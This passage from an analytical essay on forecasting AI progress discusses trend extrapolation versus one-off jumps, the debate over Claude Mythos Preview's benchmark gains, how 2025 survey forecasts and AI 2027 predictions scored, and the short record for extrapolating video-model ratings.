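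A single jump can also look like a faster trend. Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year for two years and gains an extra 6 points once, in the middle. The total gain is 34 points, so a straight line from start to finish rises 17 points a year, although the index rose at only 14 points a year before and after the jump.

### The Mythos jump

Forecasters argued for most of 2026 over whether Claude Mythos Preview was a jump of this kind. The argument began with a chart in Anthropic's system card, the technical report released with the model in April. Anthropic used its own version of Epoch's index to compare how fast scores rose before and after each of the three previous models. Scores rose 1.86 times as fast after Opus 4.5 as before it, and 4.3 times as fast after Opus 4.6, the next model, as before it. But the line after the Opus 4.6 break has only two points, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview,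 which are too few to estimate its error.

Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue. Most of the benchmarks in its index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the new score especially uncertain. It also interviewed the people behind the advance and concluded that AI hadn't helped them much, though it kept the details private.

Later that spring Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, pointed out that the jump depended on the scale. On Anthropic's version, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. Outsiders who converted its score to Epoch's public scale got about 161, roughly on trend. The subject tested also mattered. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put the model seven months ahead of the cybersecurity trend.

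Todd considered four explanations. The first was that the score was a fluke or that Anthropic was catching up with rivals, in which case later models should fall back towards the old line. The second was that Anthropic had trained a much bigger model than usual, in which case later models should stay above the line but improve at the old pace. Todd thought these two the most plausible, and noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as the previous models. The third was that models had learned general skills for long tasks, and the fourth was that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. In either of those cases, scores should keep rising at the faster pace.

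The next results were mixed. Todd had suggested watching whether Mythos would reach a time horizon of about six hours at 80% reliability. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reports a little over three hours, one doubling short. In July, Wiblin observed that Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, had improved on the preview at roughly the old pace, even though staff had used the preview in their research. This fitted the bigger-model explanation, but Wiblin stressed that the comparison rested on only two data points, two months apart.

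The evidence now leans towards a lasting change rather than a single jump. By September, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* described Anthropic's latest score as "right on its Mythos-era trend", and METR's November assessment of Anthropic estimated a 1.9-fold faster pace. That estimate is close to the lowest ratio in the April system card, so the 4.3 would still have been a badly wrong forecast.

If Wiblin's explanation is even partly right, there will be more jumps, because every year or two each company acquires enough chips to train a new largest model. Jumps that recur are part of the long-run trend, so a forecast for several years ahead would be too slow if it left them out. It would be much too fast if it extrapolated from a six-month slope that included one.

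### How earlier forecasts turned out

Despite these problems, trend lines have often been a better guide than industry sentiment. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool. Wiblin notes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was right on the existing trend, though much of the public considered it a flop.

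Growth in the computing power behind AI is also a reason to expect some trends to last. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a February 2026 post, this computing power had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, and time horizons had grown about as fast. A steady trend isn't surprising while companies keep buying chips at that rate. The post argues that this pace can't last long past 2030, when the next steps would cost trillions of dollars.

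At the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, predicted where several measures would stand at the end of the year. These forecasts can be scored, and Epoch's review gives the results. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3, which appeared while the survey was open.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
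| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, original version | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch thinks this was partly because some respondents reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extending its past scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. On RE-Bench, some respondents made the opposite mistake and forecast scores above 1.82, roughly the highest the tasks allow.

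Extending the trend would have improved the revenue forecast, but it would still have been too low. Todd puts growth among the leading companies at 3.2-fold in 2024. Applying that to the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion gives $15 billion, almost exactly the median forecast. But the OpenAI part of the starting figure was already four months old. The same growth from the true level at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, gives $20 billion. That is still $10 billion too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold in 2025.

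METR's original trend was also too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a time horizon of one hour in METR's revised data. If horizons had doubled every seven months, they would have reached about seven hours by the autumn of 2026, but the best models had by then reached about 40 hours, a working week. METR's first report had mentioned that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. Doubling every four months gives 32 hours, which is much closer, but in early 2025 the case for that faster trend was based on six data points.

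Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to react to new data by the right amount. In January 2026 Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised the estimate to 24 in case progress had sped up. In February Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra's guess for December rose to over 100. METR reported a horizon of a working week in November, which is nearer to 24 hours than to 100, so Cotra had corrected too far in response to one noisy measurement.

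Experts' predictions have been wrong in both directions. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes surprise at how good the models of late 2025 were, and again at how good the next ones were. The post on tenfold growth predicted that horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, because companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning so fast. By November the doubling time was 3.6 months, almost the same as the post's figure of 3.5.

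In April 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, the best-known expert scenario, which described month by month how AI might come to automate its own development. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the same group, AI Futures Project, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. SWE-bench scores, for example, had reached 74.5% by the middle of the year instead of the predicted 85%, although OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. The grade for time horizons depended on which version of the prediction the group used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the underlying model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published graph showed, because the graph contained an error.

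Forecasts for later years can change a lot with little new data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one forecaster's median date for automating programmers' work moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, partly because METR switched to a new set of tasks.

Nobody seems to have fairly compared a trend rule with a panel of experts by having both answer the same questions in advance. So far, simple trends have done about as well as expert judgment, and perhaps a little better, provided that the forecaster used the recent slope and the test still had room for higher scores. The forecaster still has to judge how much of the data counts as recent.

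### What this means for video

Consistent series for video are much shorter. In the saved copies of Arena's text-to-video board, only four models held first place between November 2025 and December 2026. A straight line fitted to their ratings rises about 156 points a year. With two degrees of freedom, the t multiplier is 4.3, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −50 to +360 points a year. Voters clearly preferred the later leaders, but four models are too few to establish a steady yearly rate.

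Scored tests are an even weaker basis for extrapolation. On RULER-Bench, the test of unstated rules, three versions of Alibaba's Wan model give a slope of about 14 points a year, with a margin of error of plus or minus 140 points. Most other comparisons cover only two generations, which is too few to calculate a margin of error.

The longer data series for general models can't make up for the short record on video. Epoch found that progress sped up mainly on tasks where software can check the answers. Software can check whether a video solves a maze, but not whether a scene is well lit or emotionally moving. Video ratings may also level off even if the models keep improving, because judges see only short clips.

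A cautious forecaster could assume that the next half-year will resemble the last two. The best model's lead over Sora 2 Pro on Arena grew by 66 points between November 2025 and May 2026, and by another 84 by December. A similar gain would mean voters in mid-2027 prefer the best new model to today's leader about 60% of the time. No gain is also quite possible, because the top rating did not change for almost four months last winter.
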